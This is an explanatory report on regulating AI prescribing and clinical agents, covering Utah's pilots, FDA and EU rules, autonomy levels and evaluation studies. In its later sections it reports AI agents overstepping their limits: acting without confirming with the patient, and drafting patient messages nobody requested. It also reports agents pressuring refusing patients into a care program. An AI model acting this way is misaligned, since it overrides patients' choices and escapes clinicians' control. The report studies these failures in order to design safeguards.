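Prescriptions in a Utah acne pilot carry a clinician's name although no person writes them, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026). A pharmacist can therefore trace a prescription to a clinician, but it's less clear what the clinician is answerable for.

Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* reports that Doctronic, the company behind Utah's first renewal pilot, has bought malpractice insurance that holds its system to the same standard as a physician. Yet the company's terms of service disclaim liability for the system, a problem that *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) raises. The insurance and the disclaimer can coexist, since an insurer can cover claims that the company would rather resist, but patients may be unsure whether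 they can hold the company liable. Sheppard Mullin's *Testing the Boundaries of Artificial Intelligence in Care Delivery* treats the law on this question as unsettled and suggests that the insurance may influence how courts later assign responsibility.

Under its waivers, Utah has agreed only to hold back its own enforcement for the named service, according to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026). The agreements for the state's three newest pilots don't protect participants from lawsuits or change the professional standard of care.

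Requiring a doctor's sign-off makes it easy to identify who is legally responsible, but it doesn't necessarily make the doctor a good safeguard. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for an automated system they barely control. A doctor who has a few seconds for each of several hundred renewals may be in that position.

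The other approach is to license the AI system. *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah* (Bressman, 2026) argues that generative AI (AI that produces new text or other content, often across many tasks) is more like a clinician than a pacemaker. It proposes that a national body set competency tests for entry and then monitor performance, much as medicine does with doctors. Medical training is already a kind of staged rollout, in which residents treat patients under supervision that loosens as they gain experience. The analogy fits updates less well, because an update can change an AI system much more abruptly than a licensed doctor changes.

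### American device law

Under federal law, with some exceptions, software is a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. The maker of a new device usually needs the FDA's authorization before selling it. For many products, the maker gets this authorization, called 510(k) clearance, by showing that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Novel devices of low or moderate risk can go through the De Novo route. The highest-risk devices need premarket approval, which requires evidence of safety and effectiveness.

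The authorization covers a particular intended use, so device law requires limited scope, but it doesn't rule out autonomy. In 2018 the FDA authorized IDx-DR, which examines photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease and gives a result without a specialist interpreting the image. Its maker had tested it on 900 patients at ten primary care sites, where it caught about 87% of the patients with more than mild disease and correctly cleared about 90% of the others. The system decides only whether a patient has more than mild diabetic eye disease, and patients who test positive are referred to an eye doctor.

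A maker that needs evidence from patients before it has authorization must follow the rules for investigational devices. If the study poses a significant risk, both the FDA and a review board must approve it. Lower-risk studies need the board's approval but no application to the FDA. In either case, the maker generally needs patients' consent, even if it takes no federal money. If the product is a device, these rules therefore cover much of the research by private companies that the Common Rule does not.

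The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 took some clinical decision support software out of the definition of a device. Arnold & Porter's *FDA “Cuts Red Tape” on Clinical Decision Support Software and Wearable Products* (2026) lists the four conditions, all of which the software must meet:

1. It does not analyze a medical image, or a signal or pattern from a diagnostic test or monitoring device.
2. It displays, analyzes or prints medical information.
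3. It supports a healthcare professional, or gives one recommendations, about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they need not rely primarily on it.

A tool that collects a warfarin patient's records and suggests a renewal to her doctor might qualify. An agentic system that sends the prescription itself can't meet the last two conditions, because it gives no professional a recommendation to review. Neither can a chatbot that advises patients directly. The exemption gives developers another strong reason to keep clinician sign-off, since doing so may spare them an FDA review. It also rewards sign-off that is mainly a formality, because the test is whether the software is intended to let clinicians check its recommendations, and they may not actually check them.

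On January 6, 2026, the FDA relaxed its policy on these conditions. Its 2022 guidance had treated software as a device if it gave a single recommendation rather than a set of options. The agency now intends not to enforce device rules against such software if only one option is "clinically appropriate" and the software meets the other conditions. Arnold & Porter gives the example of a program that drafts a treatment plan, possibly including medicines, for a patient with cognitive impairment. A professional then reviews, revises and finalizes the plan. The FDA also no longer automatically excludes software that supports urgent decisions, but it will still regulate programs that predict events such as a heart attack within the next 24 hours.

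Lawyers read the change somewhat differently. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) calls the treatment of single recommendations a significant departure and says such software may fall outside the definition of a device. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA’s Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) stresses that the FDA kept its interpretation of the statute and is only choosing not to enforce it. On Covington's reading, a single-recommendation tool is still legally a device, and a later administration could start enforcing the rules without asking Congress. Covington adds that the FDA gave developers no way to decide when only one option is appropriate.

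Arnold & Porter reports that the FDA removed its discussion of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence that it is wrong. Cooley reports instead that the agency moved the discussion to the fourth condition.

Goodman and Morgan (2026), in *After FDA's pivot on clinical AI, we need AI safety research*, expect this policy change to let many generative AI tools reach clinics without the FDA approval they would probably have needed before. Arnold & Porter notes that the FDA made no express change to its approach to AI. Both can be right, because a general rule about recommendations also covers those made by AI. The policy change helps software that advises clinicians, but it does not exempt software that makes decisions without their approval.

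### Approving updates in advance

Device law also limits how a company corrects a product after release. A significant change to an authorized device can require a new submission to the FDA, which would make frequent updates to an AI model very slow. In December 2022, Congress let the FDA approve some future changes in advance through a predetermined change control plan.

In such a plan, the maker describes the changes it expects to make, how it will develop and test each one, and their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorizes the plan with the device, the maker can make those changes without a new submission. A plan for a renewal system might let the maker retrain the model every three months and replace the old model only if the new one misses no hard stops on a fixed set of test cases and performs at least as well on recent records.

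This works like the automated checks software engineers run before a release, except that the regulator agrees to the pass mark beforehand. Changes made under the plan must keep the device within its intended use, so a plan for an advisory tool probably couldn't cover a later version that sends prescriptions. Removing sign-off would probably require a new authorization, even if the model stayed the same.

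A change control plan also covers only the changes that a maker chooses to make. Performance can fall even when the software hasn't changed, for instance because doctors start prescribing a new drug. Lenz (2026) similarly argues in *Regulating a Moving Target* that the performance of generative AI may drift without any discrete modification that would trigger a new test.

### The European Union and the United Kingdom

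The EU's Medical Device Regulation has applied since May 2021. Software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment generally falls into at least class IIa, and into a higher class if a wrong decision could cause death or serious deterioration in health. From class IIa upward, a notified body, which is an independent organization, must assess the maker before the product goes on sale. Much as in America, makers need evidence for a defined use before general release.

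The EU's AI Act (2024) adds duties for high-risk AI, a category that includes most AI medical devices that require assessment by a notified body. Article 14 requires makers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The person overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or override its output, and stop it.

Article 14 requires human oversight suited to the risk, the setting and the system's degree of autonomy, but it doesn't generally require a person to approve each decision first. It requires two people to separately confirm a result only for certain systems that identify people by their faces or other bodily features. A hospital could in principle comply by reviewing decisions afterwards, if its staff could detect problems and halt the system in time. That's hard to do when prescriptions reach the pharmacy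 within minutes. The EU's data protection law also restricts fully automated decisions that significantly affect a person, with exceptions that include explicit consent.

None of the Article 14 duties applies to medical devices yet. They were due to apply in August 2027, but the Omnibus, an amending law that took effect in July 2026, moved the date for AI in regulated products to August 2, 2028 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). In December 2025, as part of a separate reform of the device rules, the European Commission proposed that most of the AI Act's high-risk requirements should stop applying directly to medical devices. Device law still regulates medical AI in the meantime.

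The EU's rules on liability for software are becoming clearer than America's. Its new Product Liability Directive, which member states must apply from December 9, 2026, treats software as a product. A patient injured by defective software will be able to claim compensation without proving that the maker was careless, but she will still have to show that the software was defective and that the defect caused her injury.

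The UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency opened a testing scheme called the AI Airlock in 2024. The agency works with developers on problems that existing device rules handle badly, using simulations and trials in controlled settings. The first five technologies included a language model that answers clinicians' questions from official guidelines and a platform that monitors AI tools after hospitals install them. Admission to the Airlock, which is often called a regulatory sandbox, doesn't give a developer permission to sell its product. The scheme helps developers and the regulator work out what evidence a later stage should require, whereas Utah's scheme lets companies treat patients under suspended rules.

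### Consumer chatbots

These duties are more certain to apply to a system that sends a single prescription renewal than to a chatbot that discusses symptoms with millions of people. In January 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, which answers health questions and can draw on records that users upload. OpenAI staged the release by number of users, opening it first to a small group and keeping a waiting list. But no regulator required a silent trial or clinicians' review of the answers, or set a result that the product had to reach before more people could use it.

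The reason is largely how OpenAI describes the product. According to the Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine*, the company promises help with understanding test results and preparing for appointments, but says the chatbot isn't a diagnostic tool. The center, which studies health law at Harvard, thinks OpenAI was plausibly trying to keep the chatbot from meeting the definition of a device, but cautions that a maker's claims about intended use aren't enough to avoid FDA oversight. Gerke, a law professor who also studies the Utah pilot, told Law360 that many chatbots sold as "wellness" products might fall outside that oversight, but that clearer federal guidance would be needed to say which.

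In *ChatGPT Health Performance in a Structured Test of Triage Recommendations*, Ashwin Ramaswamy and colleagues (2026) tested the product shortly after its launch. Clinicians wrote 60 cases across 21 areas of medicine and agreed on how urgently each patient needed care. The researchers presented each case in 16 versions, changing details such as the patient's race or sex and whether a relative played down the symptoms, and collected 960 responses.

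ChatGPT Health recognized textbook emergencies such as stroke. But when clinicians had classed a case as an emergency, it recommended less urgent care 52% of the time. In some cases of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, it recommended seeing a doctor within a day or two. In borderline cases, its advice also shifted toward less urgent care when a friend or relative in the scenario minimized the symptoms.

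The 52% figure is not a reliable estimate of the share of real emergencies that the product misses. Researchers learn much less from 16 versions of one case than from 16 different cases, and real users can add details that a written case leaves out. OpenAI objected that the test didn't reflect how people typically use the product. Still, a hospital that saw this result in a silent trial would have good reason not to proceed, whereas this product had already launched when the result arrived.

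A randomized study suggests that people using language models may do worse than the models do alone. Andrew Bean and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as Medical Assistants for the General Public*, gave 1,298 people in the UK one of ten medical scenarios and asked what the condition might be and where to seek care. Participants used one of three language models or, in the control group, any source they liked. Given the scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right level of care in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in less than 44.2%, no better than the control group.

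Participants often left out important details, and sometimes failed to pick the correct suggestion from those the model offered. The three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+) are now old, so the percentages are a poor guide to current products. The gap between a model's knowledge and what a worried person gets from it is more likely to persist, and only tests with users can measure it.

Medical device law can apply to a patient-facing chatbot when its maker claims a medical use. Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference* describes the FDA's clearance of UpDoc's diabetes app, which talks with patients and guides their insulin adjustments under a plan their doctor sets. A fixed algorithm calculates the dose, and the language model only handles the conversation. UpDoc calls the app the first cleared medical software with a patient-facing language model. Oddly, ChatGPT Health didn't go through review,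 even though it will discuss almost any illness and UpDoc's app does only one narrow task.

### Can a state waive the rules for an AI prescriber?

Utah created a regulatory sandbox for AI in 2024. In one pilot, the state let Doctronic's system renew prescriptions for about 190 drugs. Doctors checked the early renewals, with less supervision planned later. The state's medical licensing board objected, but the pilot went ahead.

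Sara Gerke, Ravi Parikh and I. Glenn Cohen (2026) argue in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that Utah's AI prescription renewal pilot may violate federal law, regardless of what Utah has waived. gutsandgrowth's *AI Pilot Prescription Renewal in Utah* quotes the main steps of their argument. The system should "probably be considered a device", and it has reportedly had no FDA review. Federal law also treats a prescription drug as misbranded if someone dispenses it without a prescription from a "practitioner licensed by law to administer such drug", and misbranding can carry civil or criminal penalties. Federal law prevails where it conflicts with state law.

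The licensing objection would remain even if the FDA authorized Doctronic's system as a device, because authorization wouldn't make it a licensed practitioner. In Technology Networks' *Autonomous AI Prescription Renewals Raise Clinical and Legal Concerns*, Gerke says the plain meaning of the statute requires a licensed human. She also points to a bill in Congress, the Healthy Technology Act of 2025, that would let AI prescribe under certain conditions. Bressman reads the bill as a sign that current law is at least unsettled. As of April 2026, the bill hadn't left committee.

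Utah and Doctronic argue that prescribing is part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate. According to Becker's Hospital Review, Zach Boyd, who directs Utah's AI office, told Politico that the state deals with its own authority and leaves the FDA to work out its position. He conceded that "maybe you could call them devices". Utah is therefore arguing that the federal rules may not apply, or that applying them is the FDA's job, rather than claiming that it can waive federal law.

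The state's strongest point is that the misbranding rule refers to practitioners "licensed by law", and states issue the licenses. If a state formally licensed an AI system, it could argue that the system met the federal wording, though a court would still have to decide whether a machine can be a "practitioner". Lawmakers in Iowa, Idaho and elsewhere have introduced bills to license AI medical services, according to KSL's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*. But in its agreement with Doctronic, Utah promised not to enforce its unprofessional conduct laws against the developer, which is not the same as granting a license. On the practitioner question, Gerke, Parikh and Cohen seem to have the stronger argument.

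The argument that Doctronic's system is a medical device is also good, though no court has tested it. The system assesses whether a patient should keep taking a drug, which looks like a treatment decision, and Bressman thinks it meets the FDA's published description of a device. States govern the practice of medicine, but that authority has never exempted a tool from device law just because a doctor could have done the same job.

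The FDA has not settled the matter. In January 2026 it declined to comment on the pilot and said the issue was outside its purview. By July, a spokesperson would say only that the agency had authorized no AI chatbots and was committed to innovation and safety, KSL reports. That statement is compatible with the UpDoc clearance only if the FDA regards the app as a dose calculator with a conversational interface. Doctronic's executives wouldn't tell KSL whether they had sought the agency's permission. Lowell Schiller, a former FDA chief counsel, told Politico that the agency might defer to the state, as it has with medical marijuana, or might later require the technology to comply.

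On August 18, 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI devices. It proposes ranking their risk by how much harm a wrong output could do and how independently the system acts, from giving general information to acting fully autonomously. According to Lenz, the agency is considering benchmark tests followed by confirmation in clinical settings, possibly including "shadow deployment", another name for a silent trial. After release, clinicians might review a sample of outputs. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) adds that patient-facing products may need tighter controls, because patients are less able than clinicians to recognize an error.

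These ideas are close to the staged order that hospitals and researchers have proposed. The scale's top level seems to describe Doctronic's system well, which is hard to reconcile with the view that autonomous prescribing is outside the agency's jurisdiction. But the discussion paper isn't binding. It contains 26 questions, with comments due by October 19, and doesn't address whether the FDA already has the legal powers to put its ideas into practice. In September a government spokesperson told MedTech Dive that the exercise would inform future guidance.

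### The federal government's own exceptions

While it considers those rules, the FDA has begun to offer exceptions. Its TEMPO pilot, which began accepting expressions of interest in January 2026, lets selected makers supply digital health devices before the agency has authorized them. The makers must offer the devices through ACCESS, a program in which Medicare, the federal insurer for older and some disabled Americans, makes recurring payments for managing long-term conditions. The FDA expects to choose up to about ten American makers in each of four areas: early heart, kidney and metabolic risk; established heart, kidney and metabolic disease; chronic muscle and joint pain; and depression or anxiety.

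The conditions in FDA's *TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* amount to a staged rollout. The devices must support treatment that a clinician supervises, and they must not pose a potential for serious risk. Applicants may need to supply evidence of safety, a plan for monitoring patients, performance goals and a timetable for seeking full authorization. The FDA suggests interim reports about every six months. Device makers could learn from real use, which a silent trial can't replace, while the pilot limits the number of companies and the kinds of device.

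In return, the FDA may agree not to enforce some of its requirements, which can include premarket authorization and the rules on investigational devices, informed consent and ethics boards. The agency will decide case by case, and a doctor's ordinary duty to get consent to treatment remains. Even so, dropping the research consent requirement is harder to justify than dropping the others. Premarket review delays access, which is the problem TEMPO aims to solve, but telling a patient that her device is unproven and asking whether she accepts it takes a few minutes.

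Doctronic's plan would fit TEMPO poorly. TEMPO covers some of the conditions for which Doctronic renews prescriptions, such as high blood pressure, but it requires a clinician to supervise the treatment, and Doctronic intends to move to fully automated renewals. Renewals of blood thinners would also be unlikely to pass the test of serious risk.

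## Choosing what a system may do without approval

Before using an AI system with patients, a hospital can decide how much freedom to give it. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) treat autonomy as a design decision separate from capability. A developer can give a model very little or a great deal of freedom to act, however capable the model is.

### A scale of autonomy

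The American Medical Association (AMA) publishes the codes that American clinicians use to bill for their services, including services that involve AI. AMA's *CPT Appendix S* sorts these into three categories. Assistive software detects relevant data, augmentative software analyzes or measures it, and autonomous software interprets it and reaches a conclusion. The autonomous category has three levels, shown here in the wording AMA used before it revised the scale in May 2026, with a warfarin renewal as the example:

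| Level | What the software does | Warfarin renewal |
|---|---|---|
| I | Draws a conclusion and offers options, which a clinician must act on | The doctor sends the prescription or nothing happens |
| II | Starts an action, with an alert and a chance to override it | The doctor gets an alert and can stop the renewal |
| III | Starts treatment, which a clinician must step in to contest | The prescription goes out unless the doctor intervenes |

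The revision sharpened the definitions and kept the core structure, according to AMA's *CPT Editorial Panel strengthens AI taxonomy to keep pace with tech*.

The AMA calls all three levels autonomous, even level I, where nothing takes effect until a doctor acts. When a product is described as autonomous, a hospital still has to ask whether a person approves each action first. Level II is the hardest to judge, because an override protects the patient only if someone reads the alert in time.

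### Permissions in the health record

One agent can also have different levels of freedom for different actions, so a hospital needs to set its permissions separately.

| Permission | What an error does | Can staff undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| Read the record | Gives later steps wrong or missing facts | Yes, if they notice before anyone acts on it |
| Draft a note or message | Misleads the clinician who reads it | Yes, until someone signs or sends it |
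| Prepare an order for signature | Puts a wrong dose in front of a busy doctor | Yes, until the doctor signs |
| Place an order | Sends the wrong drug or dose to the pharmacy | Only until the patient takes it |

*Agentic Safety and Guardrails* requires no human approval for reading, but a misreading can make every later step wrong. In a case from *EHR-RobustGym* (2026), researchers asked an agent running GPT-5.4 when a hospital had documented a patient's heart-rhythm test for the second time. The agent found the right list of procedures, mistook the entry numbered 2 for a second test, and gave its date. The answer came with a genuine entry from the record, so a hurried reader would probably have accepted it.

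The handbook recommends "least privilege", giving an agent only the access its task requires. A hospital can enforce this through SMART on FHIR, a standard for controlling access to health records. For example, the hospital might let an agent read certain patients' blood tests, and the record system would block any attempt to read or change anything else. Vendors often ask for much broader access because it makes installation easier.

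Written instructions are a poor substitute for these controls. *PatientAgentBench* (Vatanparvar, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models as health assistants for simulated patients. Every model had instructions to confirm important actions with the patient first, but the weaker ones often went ahead without asking. One simulated patient replied, "Wait, did you actually send that?" If the agent had lacked permission to send anything, it could only have prepared a draft.

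### Limits on tasks, patients and drugs

A permitted task should be narrow enough that someone can write down what a correct result looks like. Renewing an existing prescription at the same dose qualifies, but managing a patient's blood pressure is too broad because the system could change a dose, add a drug or order a test. Dinc and Ardic, in *Medical AI Agents for Clinical Decision Support*, report that many medical agents already work within predefined areas of action and need explicit approval for high-impact steps.

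Limits on which patients a system may handle exclude people for whom the usual rules are less reliable, such as children, pregnant women and people with failing kidneys. A system that checks only the medical record will treat a patient as eligible if nobody has recorded her pregnancy, so it should also ask her whether she is pregnant.

Limits on which drugs a system may renew mostly reflect how much harm a wrong renewal could do. A clinic might start with statins, which lower cholesterol and rarely harm someone who takes them for an extra month without needing them. It might leave out opioids, which people can misuse, and warfarin, where a small dosing error can cause a bleed. Utah's pilots also use lists of permitted drugs. But a drug that is safe enough to list can still be dangerous in combination with another. Simvastatin, a common statin, is fairly safe for most people but can cause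 severe muscle damage when taken with the antibiotic clarithromycin.

### Hard stops and escalation

A clinic can handle that combination with a hard stop. Programmers can write hard stops as ordinary code that runs outside the AI model, so the model can't override them, and test them on invented patients before the rollout. They also need to account for missing data. A rule that stops a renewal when the patient's potassium is too high will allow the renewal if potassium hasn't been measured, unless the rule also stops renewals when the result is missing.

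A system also has to be stopped before it does damage. *A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry* first lets a system act on patients at level 3, within a defined scope and with checkpoints before irreversible steps. In its example of a dental implant robot, the dentist approves the drilling path, the robot guides the work along it, and the procedure stops automatically if something goes wrong.

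Hard stops only cover dangers that somebody foresaw, so the system also has to escalate cases when it is uncertain. *A health-conformant reading of the GDPR’s right*, a legal analysis of European data protection law, uses the term "partially automated" for systems that make medical decisions but ask for human input in some cases. Someone has to handle escalated cases promptly. If a renewal request waits for two weeks, the patient may run out of tablets, which can be as harmful as a wrong renewal.

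### Coverage and remaining error

Two numbers measure how well escalation works. Coverage is the share of cases the system handles alone. The remaining error rate is the share of those cases it gets wrong.

Suppose 1,000 renewal requests arrive, and the system would get 40 of them wrong if it handled them all. It escalates 300, and 30 of the 40 errors are among them. It then handles 700 requests alone, with 10 errors:

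coverage = 700 ÷ 1,000 = 70%

remaining error rate = 10 ÷ 700 ≈ 1.4%

The result depends on whether the system escalates the right cases:

| How the system chooses the 300 | Errors it escalates | Errors it makes alone | Remaining error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well | 30 | 10 | 1.4% |
| At random | 12 | 28 | 4.0% |
| Worse than chance | 6 | 34 | 4.9% |

With random escalation, the number of errors falls from 40 to 28 only because the system handles fewer requests. A patient whose request the system handles alone faces the same 4% risk of error as with no escalation. Escalation based on the system's confidence can be worse than random escalation if the system is most confident about cases that look routine but aren't.

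Even good escalation takes up a lot of clinicians' time. In the first row, the system would have correctly handled 270 of the 300 requests sent to clinicians. A developer can lower the remaining error rate by escalating more requests, so a low error rate means little unless the developer also reports coverage.

*MedToolFault and MedGuard* (2026), a study of agents working with faulty clinical tools, shows how large this trade-off can be. In one set of tasks, a safeguard cut the unsafe outcomes of an agent running Qwen3.5 from 12 to 0 out of 435. But the number of tasks it completed correctly fell from 481 to 297 out of 732, and it also did much worse when the tools had no faults. Improving safety doesn't always reduce coverage, though. With another model, GPT-OSS, unsafe outcomes fell from 62 to 0 and correct completions rose from 519 to 726. A third model, Ministral, did better overall on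 a different set of tasks, but its unsafe outcomes rose from 172 to 307 out of 504, which a hospital looking only at the overall score would have missed.

### Do medical language models know when they are unsure?

Good escalation requires a model to be less confident when it is wrong, and there is little evidence that medical language models are. In *Large Language Models Lack Essential Metacognition for Reliable Medical Reasoning*, Maxime Griot and colleagues (2025) gave twelve models medical exam questions, some altered so that no listed answer was correct or the question couldn't be answered. Most of the models confidently chose an answer anyway. Newer models may do better, but the heart-rhythm case shows that a much more recent one can still answer a question that the record doesn't support.

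To judge whether a model's answer is right, it may be better to ask the question several times and compare the answers than to ask the model how sure it is. Thomas Savage and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Uncertainty Proxies*, found that models overstated their confidence and that agreement among repeated answers was a better guide to which were right.

Repeating a task can also expose unreliable actions. In *Same Patient, Different Order*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) ran two small open models five times on each of 50 tasks in a simulated health record, with identical inputs each time. With a common setting for randomness, one of the models, an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama, placed at least one order in 43 tasks, and its orders differed between runs in all 43. In 26 tasks, it placed an order on some runs and none on others. With randomness turned almost off,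 its orders still differed in 11 of 21 tasks. Bellibatlu and colleagues note that these rates may not apply to larger models.

A clinic could run an agent several times on each request before anything takes effect, and escalate the request whenever the proposed orders disagree. This wouldn't catch a mistake the model makes every time, so the clinic would still need to measure, on its own cases, how many of the errors get escalated.

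### Why many steps are harder to control

An agent that renews a prescription has to match the patient, retrieve the record, check the rules and write the order. If it needs ten steps, each is 99% reliable, and failures are independent, the chance that all ten succeed is:

0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.904

About one request in ten therefore goes wrong somewhere. With 27 steps, it is nearly one in four.

In practice, the steps in a task are rarely independent. If the agent opens the wrong patient's record, every later step will be wrong too, however well the agent performs it. But later steps sometimes reveal an earlier mistake.

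Checks between steps can greatly reduce unnoticed errors. Suppose automatic checks in the ten-step example catch nine out of ten failures and escalate those requests to a clinician. About 8.6% of requests are then escalated, and only about 0.9% finish with an unnoticed error. The agent still fails as often, but most failures now reduce the share of requests it completes without a clinician instead of reaching patients.

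### Agents in simulated health records

MedAgentBench, a widely used test from Stanford, consists of 300 tasks in a simulated health record, such as finding a blood test or ordering a drug. In the original results published by Stanford HAI, the best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2, scored 69.67%. *Medmarks* (2026) reports that GPT-4.1 scored 91% in a second version, and 98% with an added memory.

These scores, which make agents look almost ready for the clinic, may overstate their ability because most of the tasks take only one step and the benchmark never carries out the orders it grades. As Bellibatlu and colleagues explain, it checks that a computer can parse the order, returns a success message to the agent, and scores the transcript. In their reruns, some of the orders went to an address where a real record server would have rejected them.

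*PhysicianBench* (Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues, 2026) is a harder test in which the orders are actually carried out. Its 100 tasks are adapted from real cases in which primary care doctors consulted specialists. The tasks take about 27 tool calls on average, and an agent must pass every checkpoint to complete one. The best model, GPT-5.5, completed 46.3% on a single attempt, followed by Claude Opus 4.6 with 31.7%. Developers have released stronger models since, so the best current agents would probably do better.

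GPT-5.5 completed 28% of the tasks on all three attempts. If every task had been equally hard for it, the figure would have been only about 10% (0.463³), so its successes were concentrated in certain tasks. A hospital setting an agent's scope can therefore look for the tasks the agent does reliably and permit only those.

About half of the failed checkpoints involved clinical reasoning. Liu and colleagues looked closely at GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 and found that the models rarely reached an outright wrong conclusion. More often, they left out a detail such as a dose or a monitoring plan. Another common failure was writing the correct action in the note without placing the order, so a doctor who read the note would assume the patient was getting the drug.

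### Two narrow systems that act alone

At least two medical AI products already make one narrow decision each without a clinician checking each result. *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (2026) finds that no current system fully reaches the highest of its three levels of autonomy, and *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now* (2026), an interview study, concludes that fully autonomous AI doesn't exist in clinical settings. That may be true of systems that manage a patient's care as a whole, but not of these narrower products.

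The first is IDx-DR (now LumineticsCore), a test for diabetic eye disease that the FDA authorized in 2018. In the trial by Michael Abràmoff and colleagues that led to authorization, primary care staff with a few hours of training photographed patients' retinas, and the system could give a result for about 96% of the patients. As a simple hard stop, it gives no diagnosis when the photographs are too poor. A false alarm sends the patient to an eye doctor unnecessarily. A missed case usually goes undetected until the next yearly test, which is serious for the few patients whose disease is advancing quickly.

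In a later randomized trial, Risa Wolf and colleagues (2024) offered 164 young people with diabetes either this test or a referral to an eye doctor. Everyone in the AI group completed an eye exam, compared with 22% of the others. The trial measured whether patients got an exam and follow-up, so it can't show whether the system saved anyone's sight. *Lessons Learned About Autonomous AI*, an article by Abramoff, Tobey and Char that the system's maker features on its website, includes in its definition of autonomous AI that the creator assumes medical liability.

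ChestLink, from the Lithuanian company Oxipit, writes reports for chest X-rays that it classifies as normal with high confidence and leaves the rest to radiologists. It received European certification in 2022. Louis Plesner and colleagues (2023), in *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI*, tested it on past X-rays of 1,529 patients at Danish hospitals. Specialists judged 1,100 of the X-rays abnormal, and ChestLink recognized 1,090 of these, or 99.1%. It classified 120 of the 429 normal X-rays as normal with high confidence.

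ChestLink would therefore have reported 130 X-rays on its own, a coverage of 8.5%. Ten of those were abnormal, so the remaining error rate was 7.7%, which looks much worse than one would expect from the 99.1%. But only one of the ten abnormalities was critical, and the radiologists had missed a larger share of the abnormal X-rays in their original reports than ChestLink did.

Coverage and the remaining error rate also depend on the patients, so a hospital can't simply adopt another hospital's figures. Suppose a clinic takes 1,000 X-rays, 100 of them abnormal, and ChestLink performs as it did in Denmark. It would clear 252 normal X-rays and about one abnormal one, giving a coverage of 25% and a remaining error rate of about 0.4%.

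### Administrative agents

Beginning with paperwork may not be safer than beginning with diagnosis. *Agentic Safety and Guardrails* makes human approval optional for low-risk prior authorizations, the requests that clinics send to insurers before certain treatments, but an administrative agent has to follow many rules over many steps. The diagnostic system LumineticsCore only answers one question about one kind of photograph.

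*χ-Bench* (Chen, Metelski and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 75 administrative tasks in a simulator with 20 healthcare apps and a handbook of 1,290 documents. The agents prepared prior authorizations, reviewed them for an insurer, or enrolled patients in care management programs. They couldn't undo a step after submitting it. The best agent, Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6, completed 28.0% of the tasks on a single attempt and completed 18.7% three times out of three.

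An agent that prepared authorizations for a clinic succeeded on 30.4% of 23 tasks when it worked alone. When a second agent reviewed its requests on the insurer's behalf, no task passed every check on both sides.

The scoring was strict: an agent failed a task if it failed any one check. Chen and colleagues also had no strong human baseline, so we can't tell how far the agents fell short of ordinary staff. Still, the results give little support for treating paperwork as an easy first job for an autonomous agent, and a lost authorization can delay a cancer drug.

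### Problems outside the scope

A system needs to recognize a much wider range of problems than the clinic allows it to handle, because the clinic can't limit what patients tell it. For example, a man who asks for his usual warfarin may mention that his stools have turned black, a possible sign of internal bleeding. The system has to recognize this even if its only permitted task is to renew prescriptions.

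Vatanparvar and colleagues tested this on 1,200 simulated conversations per model. Almost every model reliably escalated obvious emergencies. The models had more trouble with routine requests from patients with complicated conditions, and often processed these requests without asking any clinical questions. On triage, which means asking enough questions and recommending the right level of care, Claude Opus 4.8 passed in 88% of conversations and the weakest models in 32%. Scores were lowest with skeptical, stoic and terse patients, who volunteer little. The weakest models also sometimes withdrew a correct escalation when the patient objected.

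Two AI models graded these conversations and gave triage scores about half a point lower than clinicians did on a five-point scale, so the true pass rates may be higher. But even a very good model sometimes goes ahead without asking, so a clinic shouldn't let the model decide whether to ask. The clinic can require a few questions about new symptoms and medicines before every renewal, and stop the system from going ahead if an answer is worrying.

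The scope also tends to widen, and sometimes the agent widens it. In the handbook's example, an agent permitted only to route messages infers that a test result needs follow-up and drafts a message to the patient that no clinician asked for. In *χ-Bench*, after a patient refused a care program, some agents kept reframing and expanding it until the patient said yes. Chen and colleagues counted 337 such cases among 5,886 failed attempts.

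Perhaps more often, the hospital widens the scope itself. Every escalated request takes staff time, so the hospital is under steady pressure to add another drug or relax a rule, and each change looks small. But good results with statins are little evidence of how the system will handle thyroid tablets, which need different blood tests. Wolf and colleagues were more careful with the retinal test. The FDA had authorized it for adults aged 22 and over, so they studied it in people aged 8 to 21 in a separate trial.

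## Silent trials and first use under supervision

Once a hospital has decided what an AI system may do, it can run a silent trial. For a system that renews prescriptions, the trial would work like this:

1. When a patient asks for a renewal, the hospital's software sends the system the same data, at the same moment, as it would in real use.
2. The system decides to renew or escalate. The software stores the decision where the clinicians treating the patient can't see it.
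3. A doctor handles the request as usual.
4. Researchers compare the stored decision with the doctor's, and later with what happened to the patient.
5. The team corrects the faults it finds and repeats the trial on new patients.

A test on past records is easier to run, but it can make the system look better than it would in live use. Those records include blood tests that arrived late and notes finished in the evening. Kwong, Erdman and colleagues (2022) warn in *The silent trial* that live data can be delayed or incomplete when the system needs them.

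Hiding the output also keeps the comparison fair. If doctors saw the system's decisions, some would follow them, and the concordance would partly reflect the system's influence.

### A kidney model in Toronto

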